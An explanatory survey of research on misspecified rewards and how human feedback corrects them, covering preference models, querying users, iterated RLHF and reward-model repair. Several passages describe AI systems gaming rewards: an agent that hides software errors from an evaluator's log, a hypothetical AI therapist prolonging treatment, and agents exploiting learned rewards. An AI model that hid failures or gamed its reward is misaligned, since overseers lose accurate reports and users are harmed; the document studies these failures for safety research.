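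Suppose a tourist's possible models have three bottlenecks: a bridge, a market and a cathedral. The bridge is closed, and roadworks leave routes past the market or the cathedral but not both. Let p, the chance that the tourist wants a given bottleneck on the route, be ½. If the agent asks about the bridge first, a yes ends the questions because no route can include the bridge. After a no, the agent asks about the market, and it asks about the cathedral only if the tourist wants the market. The expected number of questions is 1 + ½(1 + ½) = 1.75, compared with 2.25 if the agent starts with the market. Tulli and colleagues prove that asking first about bottlenecks the agent can't reach never increases the expected number of questions.

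Their experiments compared this rule with asking about every bottleneck. On 4 × 4 grids, the rule took 2.0 to 3.3 questions on average, while asking about every bottleneck took 3.7 to 4.8. On 6 × 6 grids, the averages were 3.2 to 4.3 and 3.7 to 7.7, and the differences were at best marginally significant.

The drop from about 12 questions to 3 in three of the four 8 × 8 environments may be overstated. The paper reports "human bottleneck values" of 5.8 for these three environments and 1.6 for the fourth, exactly half the baseline's question counts of 11.6 and 3.2. If these values are bottleneck counts, the baseline's totals seem to include each bottleneck twice, and the drop was from about 6 questions to 3.

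Bottlenecks have one advantage over Mechergui and Sreedharan's list of possibly required states, which is that a bottleneck lies on every path to the goal, so the agent doesn't have to assume which path the user thinks it will choose. But the method covers only states the user wants the agent to visit. In the world with the blocked corridor, the agent would ask about the corridor and, if the user said no, cross the flower bed without asking about it.

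### What the guarantee depends on

The agent is guaranteed to satisfy the user or correctly report failure only if it has the right human model, or a set of models that includes it. Suppose the agent wrongly thinks that the user knows about the route across the flower bed. In that model, the routes through the corridor and across the flower bed are equally short. Some optimal policies visit the flower bed and some don't, so the flower bed appears on neither list, and the agent tramples it without asking.

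For methods that infer a reward from demonstrations, a small error of this kind should do limited harm. *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models* (2022) derives an upper limit on the expected error in the inferred reward, proportional to the error in the assumed beliefs about the environment. The two lists have no such limit, because one wrong belief about where an action leads can remove a state from a list.

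An agent could learn its model of the human instead of assuming it. In experiments on learning from demonstrations, *On the Feasibility of Learning, Rather than Assuming, Human Biases* (2019) found that learning how a demonstrator plans worked better than assuming a particular wrong model. In *Where Do You Think You're Going?*, Reddy, Dragan and Levine (2018) present an algorithm that learns what a person believes about the effects of actions. It observes the person performing tasks whose rewards are known, and assumes that the person's choices would be nearly optimal if those beliefs were true. If someone who wants to reach the safe state keeps pressing the switch that leads to the unsafe one, the algorithm infers that they have mixed up the switches.

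A single task isn't enough to infer what someone believes their actions do, because their actions in a navigation task would also make sense if they believed that every action led straight to the target. Reddy and colleagues therefore use several tasks, or assume that the person confuses the agent's real actions with one another and doesn't imagine impossible ones. In a study with 12 people playing Lunar Lander, the learned model of players' beliefs explained their actions better than the game's real physics did, and the researchers used it to translate each player's input into the action that would have the effect the player intended.

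Mechergui and Sreedharan cite this work when they assume that the agent has the human model, but it fits their setting only partly. The players controlled the lander themselves, so their actions revealed their beliefs about it. A user who only writes a reward for a household robot reveals much less about what they think the robot can do.

The second condition is that the user expects an optimal policy. An appendix to the paper on expectation alignment relaxes this by allowing any policy whose return in the human model is high enough. A state then counts as possibly forbidden if at least one such policy avoids it, and as possibly required if at least one visits it. Many states will be both. Since no policy can both visit and avoid a state, the agent must ask at least one question about each of these.

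The user's answers must also be true, but the mistaken belief that caused the problem can distort them. If the agent asks whether it must use the corridor, a user who still thinks there is no other way may well say yes, and the agent will give up on a task it could have done. Better wording can help. In the tea example, Mechergui and Sreedharan suggest asking "would you mind if the tea was not made with water?", so that the user learns an alternative exists.

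Finally, the number of states has to be small. Before it asks anything, the agent solves up to two linear programs for every state, each with a variable for every state-action pair. In the walkway world, going from 16 cells to 121 made the algorithm 18 times slower. Tulli and colleagues' method took more than five minutes on 8 × 8 grids just to prune the possible combinations of bottlenecks. Mechergui and Sreedharan prove that, even without rewards or chance, deciding whether a given number of questions is enough is at least as hard as planning in general, which has no known efficient method.

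Questions about features scale better than questions about states. A house with ten doors has 1,024 states for each position of the robot, one for each combination of open and closed doors. The answer to a single question about one door applies to all of these states. The 2020 algorithm from Zhang and colleagues could handle 40 carpets on a 10 × 10 grid by limiting its search for dominating policies to five seconds per question. With this limit, the robot was no longer guaranteed to pick the best question, but it still checked any policy against the user's answers before following it.

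## When the feedback itself misleads

Careful, honest feedback can still lead an algorithm to make a wrong correction. The algorithm has to rely on an assumption about how people arrive at their answers, and if that assumption is wrong, it will misinterpret sound answers. A user's false beliefs about the agent can cause this, but it also happens when the user understands the agent completely.

### Means taken for ends

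*Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) describes an assistant that sees someone choose vegetables over ice cream. The assistant should cook more vegetables if the person likes them, but look for healthier ice cream if the person dislikes vegetables and eats them for their health. Comparisons between short clips of an agent are ambiguous in the same way. People tend to prefer a clip that ends in a promising position, even if the agent has not achieved anything yet. An algorithm that assumes they are adding up the rewards within each clip will infer that the position itself is rewarding.

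The paper's main example has three states. The agent earns 0 per step in a common state, −1 in an intermediate state and M at the goal. It can move or stay. An attempt to leave the common state succeeds only with probability ε, while leaving the intermediate state always leads to the goal. The agent always returns from the goal to the common state. The intended reward ranks policies by their average reward per step over an endless run.

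Suppose M is 25 and ε is 0.1. An agent that always moves spends ten steps on average in the common state, then one in the intermediate state and one at the goal. It earns 24 in twelve steps, or 2 per step, which is the best possible. The worst policy is to move to the intermediate state and stay there, which earns −1 per step.

The value of a state is how much better off the agent is there than in the common state, if it acts well from then on. From the intermediate state, the agent earns −1 and then 25 before returning to the common state. It would otherwise have earned 2 on each of those two steps, so the value is −1 + 25 − 4 = 20. The value of the goal is 25 − 2 = 23. The table shows what happens if the agent trains on these values, or on a mixture of four parts reward to one part value.

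| | Intended reward | Value | Mixture (80% reward, 20% value) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Common state | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Intermediate state | −1 | 20 | 3.2 |
| Goal | 25 | 23 | 24.6 |
| Average per step if the agent always moves | 2 | 3.6 | 2.3 |
| Average per step if it stays in the intermediate state | −1 | 20 | 3.2 |

In the last two columns, the agent does best by staying in the intermediate state, which is the worst policy under the intended reward.

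According to Theorem 3 in the paper, standard preference learning leads to this outcome. The theorem assumes unlimited answers about pairs of one-step clips that start from the same state, so the person's answer depends only on the values of the two end states. The algorithm interprets that answer as a difference in reward, so the learned reward is the value function plus a constant. The theorem holds whenever M exceeds (1 + ε + ε²)/(1 − ε²), which is about 1.12 when ε is 0.1. Since the goal is worth reaching only if M is more than 1, the theorem covers almost every case that matters at that ε.

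With these numbers, the agent stays in the intermediate state once value makes up more than about 15 per cent of the mixture. If the goal is harder to reach but worth more (ε = 0.01 and M = 103), the threshold falls to 2 per cent. By Theorem 1, any fixed degree of mixing, however slight, produces the worst policy if M is large enough and ε small enough.

Marklund and colleagues prove this only for their example, and they concede that a real learned reward is unlikely to be an exact mixture of reward and value. They expect problems wherever an agent can rarely revisit the rewarding states but can linger in a state that leads to them. They cite an experiment by Ibarz and colleagues (2018) in which an agent trained on a learned reward played the Atari game Montezuma's Revenge, where it has to use a ladder to get a key. The agent climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Completing the level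 would have ended the game, while staying on the ladder kept earning it learned reward for being in a good position.

Their hypothetical example is more serious. Therapists treat obsessive-compulsive disorder by asking patients to resist a compulsion, such as handwashing, for perhaps a minute at first and then for longer. Suppose an AI therapist's learned reward function credits each short abstention. A cured patient stops coming, so the AI gets the most reward by repeating the one-minute exercise indefinitely.

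Value does no harm if it enters the reward through the advantage, which is how much worse an action is than the best one available. In the three-state example, moving always has an advantage of 0, staying in the common state −2 and staying in the intermediate state −3, so an agent that used advantages as rewards would always move. Apart from a constant, the advantage is the intended reward plus potential-based shaping with value as the potential, which leaves the best policy unchanged. However, according to Marklund and colleagues, *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) found that agents did poorly in tasks with separate runs when the learned reward only approximated the advantage. One possible reason is that a perfect run has a total advantage of exactly 0, so an error that raises the total for some loop even slightly above 0 makes looping better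 than finishing.

Marklund and Van Roy proposed a remedy in *Choice Between Partial Trajectories* (2024). They assume that people judge a clip by its bootstrapped return, the sum of the rewards in the clip plus the value of the state where it ends. The algorithm can then learn a reward function and a value function together. For example, suppose two five-step clips both end in the intermediate state. If the agent waited there throughout, the bootstrapped return is −5 + 20 = 15. If it waited in the common state and arrived at the last moment, the return is 0 + 20 = 20. Because the end states are the same, a preference for the late arrival must come from the rewards, so the algorithm can infer that time in the intermediate state earns less reward than time in the common state.

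Marklund and Van Roy show that, under this model of choice, the algorithm can infer the person's goals no matter what the person believes about the future. The later paper warns that perfectly separating reward from value may be too difficult in practice. In the harder version of the example, leaving 2 per cent of the value in the reward would be enough to spoil the result.

### Judging by return or by regret

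Knox, Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues (2022), in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions*, also reject the assumption that people add up the rewards in a clip. They propose that people judge how far the agent's decisions fell short of the best ones. If outcomes are certain and nothing is discounted, the regret of a clip is

regret = V(start) − [sum of rewards + V(end)],

where V is the best return obtainable from a state. Regret resembles bootstrapped return in counting where the clip ends, but it also takes into account how good the starting position was. To predict an answer, the regret model puts the difference in regret into the Bradley-Terry formula in place of the difference in return.

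One of their examples compares two clips of a car near a brick wall. In one clip, the car starts in a safe place and drives fast towards the wall, and the clip stops just before the crash. In the other, a crash looks likely at the start, but the car ends up with only a scrape. Suppose a crash has a reward of -100, a scrape has a reward of -5, and the scrape was the best outcome the driver could still achieve.

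| Clip | Return | V(start) | V(end) | Regret |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Car about to crash | 0 | 0 | −100 | 0 − (0 − 100) = 100 |
| Car escapes with a scrape | −5 | −5 | 0 | −5 − (−5 + 0) = 0 |

The return model gives a 0.99 probability that a person will prefer the car that is about to crash. The regret model predicts with near certainty that the person will prefer the other car, which scrapes a wall, and Knox and colleagues suspect that most readers would prefer it too. An algorithm that assumes the return model can only fit that preference by giving the clip with the scrape more reward than the other clip, so a correction term learned this way could teach a car to scrape walls.

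When outcomes depend on chance, the regret model ignores luck, as does the guarantee for Preference-Based Reward Repair.

Knox and colleagues prove that unlimited answers based on regret are enough to identify a reward function with the same optimal policies as the true one. Answers based on return are sometimes not enough, even if the algorithm interprets them correctly. Suppose an agent can choose between a safe option worth 0 and a gamble with equal chances of losing 10 and winning a prize. Whether the prize is 9 or 11, a person who compares outcomes without error will always rank winning above the safe option and the safe option above losing. But the gamble is worth taking only if the prize is 11.

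A more practical problem arises in tasks that end when the agent reaches a goal. Adding the same constant to every step's reward doesn't change any comparison between clips of equal length, but it can change what the agent learns to do. With a reward of −1 per step, the agent hurries to the goal. Adding 2 to every step makes the reward +1, and the agent then avoids the goal for as long as it can. Knox and colleagues report that agents in their own grid worlds did catastrophically badly without a stopgap for this problem. Starting from a written reward and correcting it gives some protection, provided that the loss penalises unnecessary corrections.

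The team tested which model fits people better by collecting preferences on Amazon Mechanical Turk, an online marketplace for small tasks. Participants compared clips of a delivery agent on a grid, which received a reward of 50 for reaching its destination, −50 for hitting a sheep, and −1 or −2 per step depending on the road surface. The regret model predicted their preferences better, and rewards learned with it produced policies better aligned with the intended reward.

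The regret model assumes that people can recognise good decisions, which is less likely when they know little about the task. It is also harder to use, because regret depends on the best possible return under the learned reward, which changes with every update. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) notes that contrastive preference learning avoids this by learning a policy directly from the answers. The paper's own approach is to influence people to answer more like the preference model the algorithm assumes. Knox and colleagues had suspected this was possible, since people seem able to judge either decisions or outcomes, depending on their training and how the question is asked.

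### How wrong the model of the person can be

Every one of these models will be somewhat wrong, so it matters how quickly errors in the model become errors in the reward. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, answer this for algorithms that infer a reward from someone's behaviour. They study three common models of the person:

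- The optimal model assumes that the person always takes a best action.
- The Boltzmann-rational model assumes that the probability of an action is proportional to e^(βQ), where Q is the return from taking that action and acting optimally afterwards.
- The maximum causal entropy model assumes that the person maximises return plus a bonus for acting unpredictably, with a weight α on the bonus.

If the learned reward has to rank all policies correctly, the optimal model tolerates no error. The Boltzmann-rational model tolerates only a wrong β, and the maximum causal entropy model tolerates only a wrong α. A wrong β is harmless because it only rescales the reward. If the person's real β is 2 and the algorithm assumes 1, it infers rewards twice as large as the real ones, but the ranking of policies stays the same.

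A wrong β did change the conclusions of inverse reward design, but there the robot learned from only one written reward, whereas Skalse and Abate assume that the algorithm knows exactly how the person behaves. They also consider a weaker requirement, that the learned reward has the same optimal policies as the true reward. The Boltzmann-rational model meets this requirement for anyone who takes every action sometimes and the best action most often.

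None of the three models is robust to even a small error in the discount factor or in what the actions do. For example, suppose that in a boat race one person assigns a reward of 10 to finishing and 0 to each lap of the buoy, while another assigns 1,010 to finishing and 50 to each lap. With a discount factor of 0.95, endless circling is worth 50/0.05 = 1,000 to the second person, so both prefer to finish by the same margin of 10. The second reward is the first with potential-based shaping added, so the two people behave identically under any of the three models.

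| Discount factor | First person: finish at once | First person: circle for ever | Second person: finish at once | Second person: circle for ever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.95 | 10 | 0 | 1,010 | 1,000 |
| 0.96 | 10 | 0 | 1,010 | 1,250 |

An algorithm that assumes a discount factor of 0.96 sees the same behaviour from both people, so it infers the same reward for both. But at 0.96 the second person's reward makes circling the better choice, so the inferred reward leads to the wrong behaviour for one of them. Skalse and Abate measure the difference between rewards on a scale from 0 to 1, and at 0.5 two rewards have almost nothing in common. They prove that keeping the error in the discount factor tiny doesn't guarantee a difference below 0.5. The same holds for a tiny error about what the actions do.

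They prove a similar result for small errors in the observed behaviour, which are inevitable when an algorithm sees only a sample of someone's actions. This result is less worrying, because their proof relies on rewards so close to zero that the person hardly cares what happens. All of these results are also worst-case. A prior that assigns low probability to 1,010 and 50 as a pair of rewards for a boat race would avoid the mistake in the table.

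The earlier upper limit from *On the Sensitivity of Reward Inference to Misspecified Human Models*, which is proportional to the error in the assumed beliefs, seems to contradict these results, but it is less reassuring than it appears. Skalse and Abate object that it measures the numerical distance between two rewards, which can be small even when the rewards lead to very different behaviour. They add that it assumes a single best-fitting reward, which most real problems don't have.

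Learning the model of the person from data does not fully solve the problem either. Skalse and Abate cite a proof by Armstrong and Mindermann (2018) that an algorithm that learns the model and the reward together, and favours simple explanations, will always have some useless solutions available. Skalse and Abate recommend testing learned rewards carefully, combining behaviour with other kinds of feedback, and using algorithms designed to withstand errors in the model.

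### Omission taken for indifference

A person who demonstrates a task may neglect something they care about. In *Robots That Know What to Ask*, Merker, Walker and Bobu give the example of someone repeatedly guiding a robot arm as it carries a cup of coffee across a table. The person concentrates on keeping the cup upright, and the arm passes a laptop at a different distance each time. With the usual methods of learning from demonstrations, the robot learns that this distance doesn't matter and later carries coffee too close to the laptop.

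The standard Boltzmann model has a single β for how carefully the person acts. Merker and colleagues give each feature i its own β_i, so that

P(τ) ∝ exp(Σ β_i θ_i φ_i(τ)),

where θ_i is the weight the person puts on the feature and φ_i(τ) is its total along the trajectory. If β_i is 0, every value of θ_i explains the demonstrations equally well. More demonstrations of the same kind would not help, so their method, Ambiguity-Sensitive Querying (ASQ), asks for a different kind.

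The program first measures how much each feature varies across the demonstrations. Some features naturally vary more than others, so it compares each variance with those from a simulated demonstrator that either attended to the feature or ignored it. It then calculates a probability for every possible set of neglected features. Suppose the observed variance in distance from the laptop is five times as likely if the person neglected the laptop, and the variance in the cup's tilt is ten times as likely if they attended to the tilt. If all sets are equally likely beforehand, the relative weights are 50 for neglecting only the laptop, 10 for neither, 5 for both and 1 for only the tilt. The probability that the person neglected only the laptop is therefore 50/66, or 0.76.

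The robot then tells the person that it is uncertain how to handle distance to the laptop and asks for new demonstrations that focus on it. When the program fits the reward, it assigns this distance a low β in the old demonstrations and a high β in the new ones, and does the reverse for the other features. If the person now keeps the arm well clear of the laptop, the program learns that the distance matters. If the distance still varies freely, the person probably doesn't mind how close the arm gets.

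In simulation, a robot arm carried a cup near a laptop and a person. A program generated ten demonstrations that ignored one or two of four features, followed by up to five new demonstrations. ASQ recovered the reward faster than asking about random features when the neglected feature was the laptop, the person or the cup's tilt, and it came close to a version with the neglected features specified in advance. Height above the table was an exception, because paths that accounted for the other three features often kept to a good height anyway. When the researchers added four irrelevant objects, GPT-5.2 first filtered them out, and ASQ again matched or beat the random methods.

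These simulations are a favourable test for the detector. The simulated demonstrator either attended to a feature consistently or ignored it completely, and the researchers had calibrated the detector on demonstrators of the same kind. Real people's attention is more likely to drift.

The researchers also ran a study in which 12 people guided a real Franka robot arm by hand. Each person taught the robot in three ways. In one, the robot asked for demonstrations without comment. In another, it showed its current behaviour first, and in the third, it named the feature it was uncertain about. The neglected feature was distance from people in one task and distance from the laptop in another. Participants gave three demonstrations per task. The researchers measured how much the new demonstrations changed the learned reward's quality, as a fraction of the full range of possible scores.

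| What the robot did before asking | Average change in reward | Workload score | Participants who preferred it |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | −0.018 | 28.1 | 2 |
| Showed its current behaviour | −0.016 | 28.3 | 5 |
| Named the feature | +0.021 | 25.6 | 5 |

Reward differed significantly between naming the feature and the other two conditions, but workload and preference did not. The improvement also depended on how the program weighted the demonstrations. With equal weights for all features, demonstrations given after an explanation changed the reward by −0.017, no better than the others. When the researchers applied ASQ's weights in all three conditions, the differences were no longer significant. Merker and colleagues argue that only an explanation justifies these weights, since the program can't otherwise determine what the person was attending to. The study therefore supports telling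 the program what a demonstration is about, but gives little evidence that people demonstrate a feature better once they hear its name.

People did respond to the explanation, and most reported emphasising the named feature. Yet their average distance from the laptop hardly changed, partly because they interpreted the request in different ways. Some showed the robot a safe working distance, and others kept the arm as far away as possible. The researchers also chose the feature the robot named, so it was always the right one, and the study didn't test detection with real people. Participants knew from the start that all four features mattered, so they couldn't be truly indifferent to any of them. Merker and colleagues suggest that a future version could first ask whether an uncertain feature matters at all. A person who answered no would then not have to give several demonstrations.

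### Feedback the learner cannot explain

ASQ can generate a question about the laptop only if distance to the laptop is already on its list of features. If it isn't, no reward the robot can represent will explain why someone keeps pushing the arm away from the laptop. A posterior over rewards doesn't reveal the problem, because it only compares the available rewards with one another. Bobu and colleagues address this in *Quantifying Hypothesis Space Misspecification in Learning from Human-Robot Demonstrations and Physical Corrections* (2020). Their robot estimates how well any of its candidate rewards can explain what the person did, and uses that estimate to decide how much to learn from the person's behavior.

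In the Boltzmann model, the robot can do this by estimating β along with the reward. Suppose it has two candidate rewards, both about the cup and the table. Pushing the arm aside has a return 2 lower than leaving it alone under the first candidate, and 4 lower under the second. With β fixed at 1, the probability of a push is 0.12 under the first and 0.02 under the second. If the robot initially considers the candidates equally likely, a single push raises the probability of the first to 0.87, although the push had nothing to do with the cup or the table. If the robot also estimates β, the best fit is β = 0, which gives the push a probability of 0.5 under either candidate, so the robot's beliefs about the reward don't change.

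Bobu and colleagues demonstrated the method on a seven-joint robot arm, using both demonstrations and physical corrections. The method protects the robot from learning something false, but the robot won't learn to avoid the laptop unless someone adds the missing feature or the robot learns it. ASQ later refined the same idea by using a separate β for each feature, which lets a robot learn from the parts of a demonstration that it can explain.

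The missing feature may also be something that only the person tracks. In the lecture notes *Reward Learning*, Van Roy (2025) points out that people may judge an agent by their own mental summary of events, which need not match the state the agent records. For instance, a passenger might mind a third sharp turn more than the first, while the car's state includes only its current position and speed. The algorithm then has to work out both what the person is tracking and how much they care about it.

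### Evaluators who see only part of what happened

Sometimes the evaluator knows less than the agent. Lang and colleagues study this in *When Your AIs Deceive You* (2024). In one of their examples, an agent installs software and a person judges the result from a log. The agent can add an instruction that discards error messages, so a clean log may mean that the installation worked or that the agent hid a failure.

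Suppose that success is worth 1 and failure −1, that half of all installations fail, and that the evaluator thinks one clean log in ten hides an error. They will value a clean log at 0.9 − 0.1 = 0.8 and a log with an error at −1. An agent that always hides errors gets 0.8 on average. An agent that leaves them visible gets (0.8 − 1)/2 = −0.1, although it does the job equally well. The hiding agent still scores higher if the evaluator is more suspicious. If they assume that half of all clean logs hide an error, the hiding agent gets 0 and the open one −0.5. Hiding an error replaces a log valued at −1 with a clean one, and the evaluator doesn't value clean logs any less as a result. Hiding errors therefore raises the agent's average score unless the evaluator is certain that every clean log hides a failure.

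Lang and colleagues represent the evaluator's guesses with a belief function, which gives the probability the evaluator assigns to each possible course of events, given what they saw. An algorithm given this function could interpret the verdicts correctly. In the example, it would treat 0.8 as an average weighted 90% towards success and 10% towards hidden failure. Adding the assumption that a hidden failure is as bad as a visible one gives success a value of 1. Without that assumption, a success worth 0.9 and a hidden failure worth −0.1 would explain the verdict equally well. The algorithm also needs the right belief function, which may differ from case to case. Lang and colleagues note, for example, that a person might be more or less suspicious of an entirely empty log than of one that shows an earlier step succeeding.

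Another remedy is to give evaluators more information. Van Roy discusses debate, a proposal in which AI systems argue about which of two trajectories is better and a person decides after reading the arguments. Debate would expose a hidden error only if one of the systems had information about it and an incentive to reveal it. Evaluators can also ask for a better view, as the raters of simulated robots did when a camera angle hid the outcome. For the software agent, the designer could record errors in a second log that the agent can't change.

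## Retraining the reward models of language models in rounds

A chatbot usually has no written reward to repair, because nobody can write a formula for how good an answer to an arbitrary question is. Developers instead train a second network, the reward model, to predict which of two answers a person would prefer. They fit it with the Bradley-Terry model, using a score R(x, y) for answer y to prompt x in place of a trajectory's return. A reward model can be as misspecified as a hand-written reward. To repair it, developers can repeat the process that produced it, an approach known as iterated reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF). Each round has four steps:

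1. The current language model writes two answers to each of a set of prompts.
2. People choose the better answer in each pair.
3. The developers train a reward model on these choices.
4. They train the language model to score highly on the reward model, then use it to write the answers for the next round.

An additive correction term leaves the written reward in place, whereas here each round can replace the whole reward.

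In step 4, developers usually apply the kind of constraint described earlier for reference policies, with the starting model π₀ as the reference. From the score of each answer they subtract

β log[π(y | x) / π₀(y | x)].

If training makes an answer ten times as likely, the natural logarithm of that ratio is about 2.3. The average of this logarithm over the trained model's answers is the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which measures how much training has changed the model.

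### Why the judgements must be on new answers

According to *Reward Model Ensembles Help Mitigate Overoptimization* (2023), when developers train against a fixed reward model, the score it gives almost always rises. The quality of the answers, judged by people's real preferences, also rises for a while but then often falls. Researchers call this overoptimisation.

The first reward model learns from the starting model's answers, but training leads the language model to write answers unlike any of those. Suppose the starting model writes 50 to 200 words, and people usually prefer the longer of two answers. The reward model may learn that length is good in itself, and the language model may then learn to write 2,000 words. None of the comparisons included answers that long. In the next round, people can see these answers and prefer the shorter ones, and the new reward model will learn from those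 choices.

Christiano and colleagues ran into this problem in 2017 with Atari games. They normally collected new comparisons throughout training, at a decreasing rate, but in one test they collected them all at the beginning. In Pong, a simple tennis game, this sometimes produced an agent that avoided losing points but did not score any, and repeated the same rally endlessly. An untrained player seldom wins a point, so the early clips probably gave the reward model little information about winning. A program had made the comparisons using the true score, so human error can't explain the failure. The researchers concluded that feedback has to continue while the agent learns.

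### Four rounds with a simulated judge

Developers who run several rounds have to decide what to carry over from one to the next. Wolf, Kirk and Musolesi (2025) compared the options over four rounds in *Reward Model Overoptimisation in Iterated RLHF*, mostly with eight random seeds each. Their language model had 410 million parameters and their reward models had 70 or 160 million. Each round added preferences on 1,000 prompts. They set the KL penalty coefficient β to 0.0001, so even a KL divergence of 200 reduced the reward by only 0.02 points, and the penalty did almost nothing to stop the language model from exploiting the reward model.

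| Decision | Options | Result with the smaller reward models |
|---|---|---|
| Which preferences to train on | The newest, a fixed-size sample from all rounds, or all of them | Using all of them worked best |
| Which reward model to use | The newest, the average or lowest score from all rounds' models, or one model with averaged weights | Combining models gave no clear gain over the newest |
| Where to start the language model | The original model, the latest one, or a point in between | Starting again from the original was most reliable |

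In the first round, the language model's real score fell below zero once its KL divergence passed about 200. By the fourth round, the score no longer collapsed when the researchers restarted from the original model, whichever preferences they used. A reward model trained only on the newest 1,000 preferences did much better than the first one, which was also trained on 1,000. The improvement must therefore have come from which answers the judge compared rather than from the number of comparisons.

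Training on the preferences from every round did better still, but by the fourth round this used four times as many preferences. Wolf and colleagues did not test training in just one round on 4,000 preferences about the original model's answers, so it is unclear how much of the additional gain required several rounds. With the larger reward models, taking the average or lowest score across the models from all rounds performed nearly as well.

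When each round continued from the latest language model, the models overoptimised again in the second round, and their average real score did not rise above zero in the third or fourth. Wolf and colleagues attribute this to a loss of variety in the model's answers after long training. Starting each round from weights between the previous round's starting and final weights led to steady improvement on average, but the worst runs did not recover. Restarting from the original model avoids carrying over this damage but also discards whatever the model had learned to do well.

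Overoptimisation shrank over the rounds but never disappeared, and most methods gained little after the third. In theory, the process could reach a stable reward model, one that the developers would get again after training a language model on it and collecting new preferences. A known proof of convergence assumes that small changes in the reward model cause only small changes in the language model's answers. Wolf and colleagues point out that their training method doesn't guarantee this.

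A reward model with 7 billion parameters, rather than a person, chose between the answers and measured the final quality. Researchers make such a judge much larger than the reward models under test because human preferences are too complex for a network of limited size to capture fully. But a language model could learn to exploit the judge too, so a high score doesn't prove that people would like the answers. The judge also doesn't reproduce the errors of raters who get tired or can't see everything that happened. The experiment is good evidence about how to manage the rounds when judgements are consistent, but weaker evidence about how many rounds human judgements would need.

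### Harmful, benign and beneficial errors

The 2026 analysis by Shang and colleagues helps to explain why judgements on current answers are so useful. In their simplified model, each answer has a logit, a number that determines its probability relative to the others. Policy-gradient training changes the logit of answer y at the rate

π(y) · (r(y) − V),

where π(y) is the answer's current probability, r(y) its reward and V the average reward of the model's current answers. The factor π(y) is the reason why errors on very rare answers hardly matter.

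Suppose a prompt has one best answer with a reward of 1, one mediocre answer with a reward of 0.8 and many different bad answers with a reward of −1 each. The language model initially gives the best answer 1 per cent of the time and the mediocre one 30 per cent. The average reward is 0.01 + 0.24 − 0.69 = −0.44. The logit of the mediocre answer rises at a rate of 0.3 × 1.24 = 0.37, and that of the best answer at only 0.01 × 1.44 = 0.014. The model comes to give the mediocre answer most of the time, and the best answer at first becomes even rarer.

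If the reward model wrongly gives the mediocre answer a reward of −1, the average falls to −0.98. The best answer is then the only one above average, so it becomes more likely from the start. The table compares this error with three others for the same prompt.

| Error | True reward | Reward given | Initial probability | Effect on training |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful: a common bad answer scores nearly as well as the best | −1 | 0.8 | 30% | The model can get stuck on the bad answer |
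| Benign: a bad answer scores too high but still below average | −1 | −0.6 | 1% | The model still learns to avoid it |
| Benign: a very rare bad answer scores well | −1 | 0.8 | One in a billion | Almost none, unless training is very long |
| Beneficial: a common mediocre answer scores too low | 0.8 | −1 | 30% | The model moves directly to the best answer |

The error in the table can do harm without ranking the bad answer above the best one. An error that did rank it higher could cause ordinary reward hacking.

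The effect of an error in the reward model depends on how often the language model gives the wrongly scored answer, so it can change from one round to the next. If the first round of training makes a rare bad answer common, an error that was benign can become harmful in the second round. Collecting human judgements on the current language model's answers helps to find such errors. Restarting training from the original language model also gives some protection, because the answer becomes rare again.

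The most accurate correction is therefore not always the most useful. Developers usually test a reward model by its ranking accuracy, the share of recorded preferences it predicts correctly. In the example, raising the mediocre answer's reward from −1 to its true value of 0.8 would make the reward model more accurate, but training would then stall.

Shang and colleagues tested their harm-based accuracy measures by training four language models with each of 13 reward models, using a separate reward model as the true reward. One measure doesn't count a wrong ranking if all the rejected answers score below the language model's average. It usually correlated better with the language model's improvement than ordinary accuracy did, but every measure's correlation stayed below 0.4, and some were negative. Giving more weight to likely answers did not consistently help, even though, in theory, errors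 on unlikely ones should be harmless. A developer choosing between two corrections therefore still has to train a language model with each and examine the answers.

The researchers found a similar effect when a program can check the answers. They gave a language model prompts with two requirements, such as starting the response with a verb. One reward gave half a point for each requirement met, and the other gave one point only if the answer met both. When the model already met one requirement much more often than the other, half points could lead it to learn only the easier one. When the two were about equally hard, both rewards tended to work. In some cases, though, half points succeeded and the stricter reward failed.

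An error that helps policy-gradient training can do harm when a developer uses the same reward model to choose one of 16 answers from the untrained language model. The best answer will be among them only about 15 per cent of the time. In most other cases the mediocre answer is the right choice, but the reward model gives it −1, no more than it gives the bad ones.

### Using a reward model to find its own failures

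In ordinary iterated RLHF, training the language model exposes faults in the reward model as a by-product. *Teach a Reward Model to Correct Itself* (Pathmanathan and Huang, 2026) describes REFORM, a method that searches for these faults directly.

To find good answers that score too low, the researchers use a language model trained on human preferences. It writes an answer one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. At each step, the program picks one of the five most likely next tokens that keeps the reward model's score low. The answer should still be acceptable, because the language model was trained well and every token was among its most likely choices. To find bad answers that score too high, they train another language model on reversed preferences and pick tokens that raise the score.

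An additional term is meant to keep the text fluent. The paper prints this term with a plus sign in the search for low scores, which would favour unlikely tokens if its weight is positive. Some of the published examples are indeed garbled. In one, a user asks what to put in someone's shampoo as a prank. The reward model gave 0.73 to the original dataset's answer, which suggested dirt, cat litter and crushed vitamins that might cause an allergic reaction. The search produced a rambling, misspelt refusal that scored −3.56.

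The program starts from the 5 per cent of training pairs that the reward model predicts most confidently, because earlier work suggests that these pairs strongly influence the model. A new good answer counts as a failure if it scores below the original bad one, and a new bad answer counts as a failure if it scores above the original good one. The program pairs each failure with the original answer it should have scored above or below. The researchers then train a new reward model from scratch on the old and new pairs.

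| Dataset | Original pairs | Pairs with REFORM | Accuracy before (%) | Accuracy after (%) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic Helpful-Harmless | 42,537 | 46,790 | 63.28 | 62.69 |
| PKU BeaverTails | 73,907 | 81,297 | 68.75 | 67.01 |

The totals include two new pairs for every pair selected, which would mean every search succeeded. But Pathmanathan and Huang acknowledge that the search for high-scoring bad answers often failed. The table may therefore include unsuccessful answers that the program later discarded.

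Accuracy on 512 ordinary test pairs fell slightly, but the new reward models were more robust when a language model had altered the test answers by padding them, or by misspelling, repeating or capitalising harmful words. The paper reports an average improvement of 35 to 45 per cent, although performance was slightly worse for capitalisation. These changes are mostly superficial, so the result is little evidence of how the reward models handle errors of substance, such as bad medical advice in fluent prose. Language models trained with the new rewards gave answers that were about as harmless as before or slightly more so, as rated by Google's Gemini.

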